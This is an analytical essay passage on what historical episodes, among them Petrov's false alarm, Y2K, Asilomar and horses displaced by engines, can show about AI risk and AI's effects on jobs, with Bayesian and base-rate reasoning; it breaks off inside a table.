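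The alarming reading draws on incidents such as that of September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer signaled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

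Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, although he later said he had been only about half sure. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

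That night adds nothing to a count of wars but adds one to a count of near misses. How much weight the near miss deserves depends on what would have happened if Petrov had reported the satellite warning as real. He had no authority to launch anything, so the decision would have passed to the officers above him. If they would have waited for radar confirmation, several safeguards remained and the system was more reliable than the story suggests. If they would have acted on the satellite warning alone, avoiding war depended on Petrov's hunch.

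The long peace is only weak evidence that the safeguards against accidental nuclear war are reliable. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once a decade. If the remaining safeguards fail one time in 1,000, we should expect an accidental war about once in 10,000 years. If they fail one time in 20, we should expect one about every 200 years. The chance of getting through 81 years without such a war is about 99% in the first case and 67% in the second, so the long peace favors the first by only about one and a half to one.

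Better evidence would come from records of what Soviet commanders had orders to do after a satellite warning, or of how officers behaved in exercises when they believed an attack was real. Such records would show how many safeguards were left. Without them, experts tend to interpret near misses to fit the theories they already hold, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found.

Petrov's false alarm could end without harm only because people had a few minutes to doubt the machine. It is therefore relevant to AI forecasting mainly for systems that advise people, particularly on military decisions.

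### Y2K

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that stored 1999 as 99 might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates. During the 1990s, companies and governments searched through old programs and repaired them. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, including around $100 billion in the United States.

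When the year 2000 arrived, very little went wrong. The Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites for a few hours, and slot machines stopped at racetracks in Delaware. Many people concluded that experts had frightened the world into wasting a huge amount of money. Many of the programmers who had done the work were annoyed, because they thought it had prevented more serious failures.

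The Y2K bug was real. In the 1990s, cash registers at a Michigan grocery store crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. The dispute is about how much would have broken if people had made far fewer repairs.

Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for Y2K late and spent comparatively little. The US State Department was worried enough to let staff leave its embassies in Russia and Ukraine before the New Year. But the countries that prepared less also had few serious failures, which is the best evidence that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

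The comparison between the United States and countries that did little Y2K repair work isn't conclusive. Some of those countries depended less on computers, and all of them could use corrected software from American and other foreign suppliers, so they benefited from repairs that others had paid for. A better test would compare many organizations that ran the same old program in the same way, some of which repaired it and some of which didn't. Engineers could also run unrepaired programs with the clock set forward and count how many failures were serious and how many were merely embarrassing.

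An average over the whole world economy also misses the harm that the few failures did to individuals. In 2000, the Y2K bug caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Which side credits prevention depends on the episode. With nuclear weapons, optimists credit safeguards for the good outcome and pessimists credit luck. With Y2K, people who worry about new dangers credit prevention, since it means the alarm was justified. Their reading is also hopeful, because it implies that people can remove a danger if they take it seriously in time.

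The Y2K bug was unusually easy to fix because everyone knew the deadline, programmers understood the fault, and anybody could test a repair by changing a clock. AI may be harder to fix, because researchers have no agreed date for when it might become dangerous and no comparable test for whether they have succeeded.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread among people. In 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work, in which researchers join genetic material from different organisms.

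About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They advised against doing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued stricter guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as nothing went wrong.

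No recombinant bacteria from a laboratory are known to have caused an epidemic. By 1982, patients with diabetes could buy human insulin made by such bacteria.

On one reading, the biologists' fears were unfounded. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. The rules also hindered research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British biological defense site, because it needed a laboratory with the strictest containment. The work there failed, and a rival group succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover.

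On the other reading, Asilomar is an example of how scientists ought to behave. The scientists involved noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, paused their work, and resumed it with precautions that they loosened as they learned more. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about risks from AI, held a conference at the same site in 2017 and published the "Asilomar AI Principles".

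Here the absence of an epidemic is almost useless as evidence, because we would expect it whether the bacteria were harmless or the precautions worked. Experiments were more informative. In the late 1970s researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice didn't become infected, and the altered bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. Other work showed that the weakened laboratory strain did poorly in the human gut. These results favor the view that the original fear was mostly mistaken.

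But that doesn't make the alarm needless, because nobody had those results in 1974. The pause delayed some kinds of experiment by a few months, and a short delay to find out whether a danger is real can be sensible even when it turns out not to be. Critics of the caution have a stronger case against the later years of regulation, which were more burdensome and taught less.

A pessimist can also ask whether the outcomes counted should include deliberate misuse. Asilomar's organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning such weapons, began a secret program that used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Asilomar may have handled accidents well without affecting people who meant harm.

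Under either reading, the biologists' pause is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because it was easier to agree on. There were only a few hundred biologists, most of them knew one another, and hardly any money depended on their work then. AI companies would have to stop while their investors waited for returns and their competitors decided whether to join them.

### When an episode should change nobody's mind

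An episode that is equally probable on two views, like the old panics, gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose, for example, that Anna is evenly divided between two explanations of Y2K. The "false alarm" view is that little would have broken even without the repairs, while the "successful repair" view is that the repairs prevented widespread breakdowns.

She first considers the quiet New Year in the United States. Its probability was, say, 95% under both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. Both sides mention this fact more than any other, but it should not change either side's view.

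Anna starts out 50% confident that Y2K was a false alarm, then considers Italy's quiet New Year. She thinks this had a 90% probability if the alarm was false, but only 30% if repairs prevented disaster, since Italy had done fewer of them. The likelihood ratio is 3 to 1, so her confidence in a false alarm should rise to 75%. Her friend Ben thinks repaired software from abroad protected Italy almost as well as its own repairs would have, so he puts the second probability at 80%. His ratio is only 1.125 to 1, so if he also started at 50%, he should move to about 53%. Anna and Ben can now find out how much of Italy's software came from suppliers who had already fixed it, instead of arguing about whether Y2K was a hoax.

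The same rule applies when someone uses these episodes to argue about whether people will keep advanced AI under control. Printing enriched cities, helped start wars and spread witch-hunting manuals, and that history seems about equally likely whether or not people will keep control of AI. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 20% before hearing it should still put it at 20% afterward, whichever half of the story they heard first.

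## Human labor: the Luddite fallacy against the horse

People also use analogies to argue about whether AI will leave most of us without paid work. Optimists point to two centuries of workers who feared machines and whose grandchildren had better jobs. Pessimists point to horses, which were still needed for work as canals and railways spread, but were later replaced by tractors and cars.

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods. The *Luddite fallacy* is the belief that replacing workers with machines must reduce total employment. Economists also call it the lump-of-labor fallacy, because it assumes there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so any work a machine does leaves less for people.

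### Why machines have not used up the work

Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a day. A new loom lets each of them make 20 yards, and competition halves the price. If customers still buy 1,000 yards, 50 weavers lose their jobs. But if the lower price leads customers to buy 3,000 yards, the trade needs 150 weavers. Even if customers buy only 1,000 yards, they save half of what they used to spend on cloth, and whatever they buy with the savings gives other people work.

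Machines can also make the remaining human work more valuable. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT economist David Autor argues that journalists and even experts overstate how much machines replace workers and overlook how much machines help them. In his account, computers take over routine tasks that programmers can reduce to rules, which increases people's advantage in problem-solving, adaptability and creativity. That division of labor looks less secure now, because AI models learn from examples and can do a lot of work that nobody has reduced to rules.

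In a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation takes some tasks away from people, while inventors create others that people initially do better than machines. Website design, for example, was not a job in 1980. People keep their share of the work as long as new tasks appear about as fast as machines take over old ones, which the model doesn't guarantee.

### What the Luddites got right

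The Luddite fallacy is a mistake about total employment in the long run, but the Luddites were worried about their own trades and wages. Historical evidence supports that worry better. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

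The pause in the title is the earlier period, which Friedrich Engels described in his book on the English working class. Allen finds that real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, the worst years of the pause. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average real wages began to rise.

Much of the gain went to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late 18th century to over 40% by the middle of the 19th. Labor's share fell from about 60% to around 50%. Allen attributes both the pause in wage growth and its end to the demand for capital. The new technology needed a lot of machinery, which made capital scarce and profitable. Owners reinvested their profits until the country had enough machinery, and wages then rose along with output.

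Other economic historians dispute parts of this. Gregory Clark believes wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the figures Allen uses, so workers gained the most. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* argues that technology improved too slowly in those years to raise either wages or productivity much, so the period isn't an example of rapid labor-saving progress sharply reducing labor's share of income. If that is right, we can learn less from the episode about the effects of fast automation.

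Average pay stalled in early industrial Britain, and Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States were also flat after 1970, while output per worker grew and wages became more unequal. The reassuring analogy is therefore better evidence that work will survive than that today's workers will do well.

### How the horse lost its job

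The economist Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973, thought human labor might eventually follow the horse in being "first diminished and then eliminated". Brynjolfsson and McAfee revived the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but by 1960 only three million were left. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put the fall at nearly 88%, which implies a peak of about 25 million. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) dates "peak horse" to the 1910s.

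The analogy is uncomfortable because horses had done well for so long before then. A horse towing a canal barge could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on a discussion forum, cheaper transport instead led people to ship far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew.

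Railways were a more serious threat to working horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the new railway had reduced that to one. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that working horses would disappear would have had to explain decades of failed predictions, and a critic could have accused them of the lump of labor fallacy for assuming that the amount of work for horses was fixed.

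A railway engine could replace a horse only where there were tracks. Early tractors were also a poor substitute, and a 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that they would always keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. But engineers kept improving engines, and eventually tractors, cars and trucks could do nearly everything horses did.

Leontief's timing was bad. He warned in 1982 that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and it was above 10% when his article appeared. As Conversable Economist (2016) points out, the rate has since fallen to 5.5% or lower in several periods. This is evidence against the view that the computers of 1982 were about to replace people in general. It is much weaker evidence about how a machine that could do all human work would affect jobs, because no such machine existed.

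### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Some economists say that people will always have useful work because of *comparative advantage*. Under this principle, two parties can gain by dividing work even if one is better at everything, because the weaker party can do the task at which it is least far behind.

The essay on horses applies comparative advantage to a farm. In a day, a horse can plow one acre or haul one ton for five miles (five ton-miles), while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, where it is a fifth as productive as the tractor, compared with a tenth in hauling. If a farmer has three acres to plow and the horse plows one, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

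So the horse still contributes something. But if hauling pays 20 cents a ton-mile, the extra work earns $2 a day, and feeding and looking after the horse costs $3, so the farmer loses $1 a day by keeping it. Clark, who is hopeful about workers in the Industrial Revolution, described the same problem in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He wrote that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that the wage would not have paid for its feed.

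The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but machines still replaced horses. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse were the problem, since tractors made hay cheaper but not stables, vets or the farmer's time. A reader adds that horses also became less useful as towns rebuilt their streets for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. Something similar could happen to people. If most of a company's staff are AIs that exchange information in seconds, a human colleague who needs a meeting becomes less productive without getting any worse at the job.

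### A ceiling on wages

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what an employer will pay a person to do work that a computer can also do. Suppose a unit of computing costs *r* dollars an hour and makes *q* items in that time, while a person makes *h* items. Each item costs *r/q* dollars to make by computer, so no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for one. The hourly wage therefore cannot exceed

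*r × h / q*

If an hour of computing costs $10 and makes five items, and a person makes one item an hour, an employer would pay the person at most $2 an hour. If demand from other buyers raises the price of computing to $500 an hour, that ceiling rises to $100, even though the computer is still five times as fast. A person who needs $15 an hour to live on can get by on this work only if computing costs at least $75 an hour.

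Comparative advantage guarantees that an hour of a person's work has some value as long as computing does, because everything the person makes frees some computing for another use. The best job for a person is the one where the computer's advantage over them is smallest, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that this job pays enough to live on.

The optimistic answer is that computing will stay scarce because AI will always have something better to do. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* through the old comparison of humans trading with ants. A far superior being might still leave some jobs to the ants, because doing them itself would mean giving up something more valuable.

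This works only while the price of computing stays high relative to what computers can do. A price of $500 is a strong incentive to build more computers, which pushes the price down. Better software also lowers the ceiling. If it lets the computer in the example make 50 items an hour instead of five, the ceiling drops from $100 to $10, even if the price stays at $500.

A low wage would matter less if AI also made everything people need very cheap. Someone earning $2 an hour could live well if rent, food and medicine cost a hundredth of what they do now. But as with the horse, some costs may not fall with the others. AI could make a house cheaper to build without making more land in the middle of a city.

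Employers can also spend money on making people more productive, whereas engineers had few ways to keep improving the horse. In a simple model that the essay's author sketches in the discussion, a company divides its equipment between people and robots. If labor receives two thirds of the income from work done by people, as is usually assumed, wages hold steady when the technology that helps people improves a third as fast as the robots do. If robots improve by 9% a year, people's tools have to improve by 3%. At 1% or 2%, wages would fall, and eventually nobody would find it worthwhile to equip a human worker.

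### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) builds the wage ceiling into a model of a whole economy. The model makes two large assumptions: that people learn how to use a finite amount of computing to do every kind of work, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He divides work into *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which need not. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, while arts, crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. A limited number of people can't expand bottleneck work forever, so computers eventually take on every kind of it, alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

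Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage. In many textbook examples each side specializes, but specialization need not be complete when one side is much larger. A huge country that trades with a tiny one still has to make some of everything, and its costs then set the prices. In his model the huge country is the world's computers. A person can earn at most the price of the computing needed to replace them in the task that takes the most computing. People whose work nobody has automated earn less than this, because otherwise companies would automate it.

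Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero even if pay itself doesn't fall. If total wages stay at $15 trillion a year while the economy grows from $30 trillion to $3,000 trillion, workers' share drops from 50% to 0.5%.

To show how small the share could become, Restrepo counts each person as equivalent to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and cites an estimate that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Human work would then be worth far less than a trillionth of the total. But he puts the capacity of all current computers at 10²¹, and on the same figures eight billion people still exceed that by a factor of thousands. His result describes the economy's eventual state, which may be a long way off.

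His most reassuring result is that total wages would be higher than before computers took over any work, though some workers may still lose. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. They would produce as much as the same number of workers did in the past. If they had been earning less than the value of that output in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone as productively as they can.

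The argument fails, as Restrepo says, if other resources are scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Horses had this problem. A herd could have gone on living without tractors only if somebody had given it pasture, and people had more profitable uses for the land. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy too, and shows that wages plus the income from scarce resources would rise in any case. But the gain could go to landowners, so this result doesn't reassure tenants who have only their labor to sell.

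How automation unfolds matters as well as where it ends. If computing is the limit, companies automate a task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile, so workers have time to move to other tasks. But if the limit is knowing how to automate a task, companies do so as soon as someone works it out, and pay can drop suddenly. A sudden drop is certain once computers can do everything a worker can, because the worker has no other task to move to.

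### Objections to the model and later work

In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation. Restrepo compares an economy with full automation to one with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could leave workers worse off. Thompson and his colleagues cite evidence that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

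They also doubt that computing will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. They concede that the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If they are right, computing will stay expensive and the ceiling on wages will stay high for longer, so the slowdown would protect human office workers even as it disappointed AI companies.

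*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption that all work is about equally hard to automate. The paradox is that mathematics is fairly easy for computers, while everyday skills, such as walking over rough ground or handling objects, are very hard. A robot plumber that needs an enormous amount of computing to replace one pipe has a tiny *q*, so the ceiling on a human plumber's wage is high. If essential physical work takes enough computing, people can keep it for a long time, and labor keeps a real share of income. People keep that work forever only if it cannot be automated or the supply of computing stops growing.

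*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes tasks whose results a machine can measure from those whose results it can't. Pay for measurable work falls toward the cost of computing, however much skill the work takes, while pay for the rest has to rise with the economy. But that pay collapses too once somebody finds a way to measure the work. Horses similarly kept the job of hauling goods to the railway station until trucks could do it.

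### People are not horses

These models explain what the market would pay for labor, but they don't show how people would live, because people have ways of getting by that horses lacked.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own capital. If profits replaced wages and everybody held an equal share of the companies, nobody would need a job. But ownership is very unequal. They cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. They point to Alaska for a possible remedy. The state invests part of its oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year.

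Alaskans have the Permanent Fund because they voted for it, by two to one. Horses couldn't vote, and Leontief noticed this difference, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that he missed important ones. He joked that horses able to join the Republicans or the Democrats might have gotten some money out of Congress. People can also revolt, and have often done so when they felt the economy had no place for them.

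Votes may protect people less if a few owners become extremely rich. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers also have more leverage while employers still need them, since a strike is little threat to an employer who can do without the strikers. People who accept the horse analogy therefore have a reason to press for a share of the profits before wages fall.

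People are customers as well as workers, but companies would not have to keep paying wages to have buyers. The buyers could be wealthy owners or people living on dividends. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject a related argument, that endless human wants guarantee full employment. Demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century, but that did not help horses once engines could supply it.

A better reason for hope is that customers sometimes want a person. They pay to watch human athletes and actors, and regulars go to a bar partly for the bartender. A faster machine is not a substitute in such cases, so the wage ceiling doesn't apply. Restrepo thinks people exaggerate how common these cases are. He suggests that few parents would deny a sick child a much better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Horses also had protected jobs, in racing and pony rides, but too few to employ 25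 million animals. How many people such jobs could support depends on how much of their income others choose to spend on human company, which we can't learn from horses.

Even the fate of horses did not depend only on their market value. Many farmers grew attached to their horses and kept them after buying a machine. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only about 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The analogy is a reason to worry about wages, but it is a poor basis for predicting what people would do for one another.

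### What the employment data can show so far

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll company ADP's records on millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper compares occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do less, and compares age groups within each.

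GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports on a study that found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. US employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

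The 19% gap compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and the less exposed group grows to 110 while the exposed group shrinks to 89, the gap is 19%, but employment in the exposed group has fallen by only 11%. Employers could have caused that entire fall by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off.

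Erik Brynjolfsson suggests that AI has less effect on what senior workers know, so they compete with it less. Others doubt that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He said remote work is a more likely explanation. A New York Fed analysis found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. It also found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

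Two other analyses support the same conclusion. Employ America notes that recent graduates were losing ground to other workers well before September 2023, when only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment rose over three years among young people without degrees as well as among graduates. Young people without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so something other than AI was probably hurting both groups.

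Not all of these findings contradict the Stanford result, because they measure different things. For example, a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Deming's point about timing is a good reason to think that AI didn't start the decline, but a weaker reason to think that AI plays no part in a gap that was still widening in 2026, unless remote work has kept spreading too.

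The remote-work explanation is hard to rule out because many jobs that are exposed to AI can also be done from home. A customer service agent, for example, can often work from home, and an AI can often do part of the work. To help separate the two explanations, one could compare exposed jobs that need someone on site, such as some receptionists' jobs, with equally exposed jobs that people can do from home. If AI is responsible, beginners' job prospects should be getting worse in both groups.

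Even if AI caused the entire gap, we still couldn't tell from it whether workers today are more like weavers or horses. Weavers lost work to the power loom while total employment in Britain grew, and coach horses lost work on the road from Liverpool to Manchester while the total number of working horses grew. Losses in a few occupations while total employment rises are about equally likely under either analogy, so the 2026 figures are hardly any evidence for one over the other.

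The two histories differed only in whether displaced workers could find other work. In 1833 a coach horse could switch to hauling freight to the railway station, but by 1933 trucks did that job too. It would therefore be more informative to track whether the young people who didn't get jobs in customer service or programming found other work, what it paid, and how soon AI could do it too.

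## Possibility proofs against base rates

The decline of the working horse proves that a long run of good outcomes can end, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such runs end.

In arguments about whether AI could end human control, the claim that humans displaced other primates is a *possibility proof*, a real case showing that an outcome can happen but not how often. The claim that no technology has ended humanity gives a base rate of zero. Both claims are true, so neither refutes the other.

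Historical analogies do refute some extreme claims. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but it doesn't show whether black swans are one in ten or one in a million. Similarly, the fate of gorillas disproves the claim that a species can never lose control of its future to a more intelligent one, and the record of technologies such as electricity disproves the claim that most inventions destroy their inventors. Hardly anyone believes either claim, so a debater who answers one analogy with the other is mostly attacking a view that the opponent doesn't hold.

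Finding a black swan proves nothing about the color of geese. Similarly, humans' power over gorillas proves something about humans and AI only if AI could have whatever gave humans that power.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a die to separate whether something can happen from how often it happens. You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so your evidence that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so a star has a *plausibility* of 4/6. If someone asks you for a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. This assumes the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen.

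In these terms, a possibility proof raises the plausibility of a catastrophe. It removes a reason to rule it out, but adds little reason to expect it. A base rate is like the answer of 1/3, with past technologies as the visible sides, and it holds for AI only if AI resembles them. Lohn adds that someone who puts the risk at 25% might mean that the evidence is 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against, or that it is 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A government that was told about the ignorance would have more reason to fund research, but it would still need some kind of estimate to decide what to do in the meantime.

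### Counting technologies

The usual way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *N* cases, Laplace's rule puts the probability that it occurs in the next case at

*(s + 1) / (N + 2)*

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each case without the outcome makes high frequencies less likely, and the formula gives the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their updated probabilities.

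No technology has ended humanity, so *s* is zero. The rule of succession then gives 1/102, or about 1%, for 100 past technologies and about 0.1% for 1,000. Counting more technologies cuts the estimate to about a tenth without adding any information about AI. (The rule of three, used earlier for a run of failed fears, gives higher numbers because it gives an upper limit.)

Nobody knows how many technologies to count. Electric light, the telegraph and the refrigerator could be three technologies or three uses of one. The United States has issued more than 12 million patents, and counting each as a technology puts the risk below one in ten million. Someone could also count only inventions that might plausibly kill most people. If those are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, *N* is 2 and the rule gives 25%. That count isn't obviously worse than the others, because surviving inventions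 that could never have ended humanity, such as the zipper, is no evidence about the risk from AI.

The rule's starting assumption also gives implausible results. With no past cases, it gives a probability of 1/2, so the first stone tool would have had an even chance of wiping out the species. With 100 safe technologies behind us, it gives a chance of 101/201, or about 50%, that the next 100 will all be safe, which an optimist who quotes the 1% would probably not accept.

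The base rate is also subject to selection bias, because nobody can observe their own extinction. Suppose 1,000 civilizations each invent 100 technologies, and every technology has a 0.1% chance of being fatal. About 905 civilizations survive. In another 1,000 civilizations, the chance is 5% per technology, and about six survive. Historians in all 911 surviving civilizations find that no past technology was fatal, whichever group they belong to.

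A historian who didn't know which group her civilization belonged to should bet on the safer one, since it contains 905 of those 911 civilizations. If we can reason the same way, our own perfect record is some evidence of safety, although some people infer that it is none. Whether we can reason this way depends on whether we may treat our own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute.

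Disasters that leave witnesses avoid this problem. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a third of humanity, and historians would know about them. No invention has killed that many people in a single disaster. This supports the optimists better than the absence of extinction does, though the evidence still comes from inventions that did nothing unless people used them.

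### How often newcomers do harm

An example used to prove that something is possible comes from a class of cases that has its own base rate. Someone who cites rabbits in Australia as a warning has picked an introduced species that thrived, and the base rate must also include the introduced species that died out or settled without causing much disruption.

Ecologists traditionally estimate how often introduced species become pests with the "tens rule", as described by Pearson (2024) in *Biological Invasions*. About 10% of the species that arrive somewhere new survive there, about 10% of the survivors establish a lasting population, and about 10% of those become pests. By this rule, about one in 1,000 arriving species becomes a pest.

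Later counts are mostly higher. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, tracked freshwater fish, mammals and birds introduced from one continent to the other. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread, so about a quarter of the introduced species spread. For plants, *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024) found that an average of 17% of established non-native species do harm at the scale of a country and 25% at the scale of a continent. Rates in well-studied places ranged from 7.2% to 33.8% and were higher on islands.

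The broadest count comes from a United Nations-backed biodiversity panel. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that people have established more than 37,000 species outside their natural range, and that studies document harm from more than 3,500, a little under 10%. The share ranges from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates. These percentages leave out species that arrived but failed to establish themselves. Nobody knows how many there were because, as *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out, most failed introductions go unrecorded.

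The rate also rises with time. In *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, Schmidt and Drake (2011) looked at 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii. Only 1.8% had become weeds, but 11% of those introduced more than 80 years earlier had. Someone who judged the plants after ten years would have underestimated how many would become weeds, and today's AI agents have existed for less time than that.

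The most instructive group for AI may be the insects and other organisms that people release to attack weeds. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, 61% of them become established, partly because people release them in large numbers, but only 0.8% seriously damaged populations of plants they were not meant to attack. Biologists generally test these species before release to see what else they eat. AI developers also release their products deliberately, in large numbers and after testing, so this group suggests that careful selection can keep the rate of serious harm low even when most newcomers survive. The comparison supports the optimists only to the extent that tests of AI are as informative as tests of an insect's diet.

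Harm is also a much lower threshold than extinction. Roy and colleagues find that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. But 90% of the extinctions caused mainly by invasive species happened on islands, where native populations were often small and had nowhere else to go. The share of introduced species that drive another species to extinction must be far below 10%.

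Humans have a much worse record as newcomers. Australia lost nearly nine in ten of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals after people arrived. North America lost about seven in ten and South America about eight. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about two in ten. The climate was changing during some of these losses, and researchers disagree about how much hunting contributed. After people settled Madagascar, at least 17 species of lemur died out, including one about the size of a gorilla.

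Other primates now live in a world that humans control. Biologists consider about 60% of the roughly 500 primate species threatened with extinction, and about three quarters have shrinking populations. All the other great apes are endangered, but none of their species has died out in modern times, and mountain gorillas have become more numerous since people began protecting them. At least four other kinds of human, our closest relatives, were alive 100,000 years ago. All of them are now extinct, though some of their DNA survives in people today.

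The base rate for the species class depends as much on which outcome is counted as on which cases are included. The rate of extinction is tiny for introduced species and, so far, zero for great apes in modern times. If the outcome is instead losing control of the future to a more capable species, the rate is close to 100% for primates. But the hundreds of primate species are close to a single case for estimating what a more intelligent species does, because that species was humans every time.

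### Mixing the two classes

A person who can't decide whether AI belongs with technologies or with species can use both, giving each a weight for how well it seems to fit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI belongs with species and 0.1% if it belongs with technologies. If *w* is the weight on the species class, the overall risk is

*w × 30% + (1 − w) × 0.1%*

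A weight of 5% gives a result of 1.6%, and a weight of 50% gives 15%. The table also shows the results if the species class carries a risk of only 3%.

| Weight on the species class | Overall risk if that class carries 30% | Overall risk if that class carries 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
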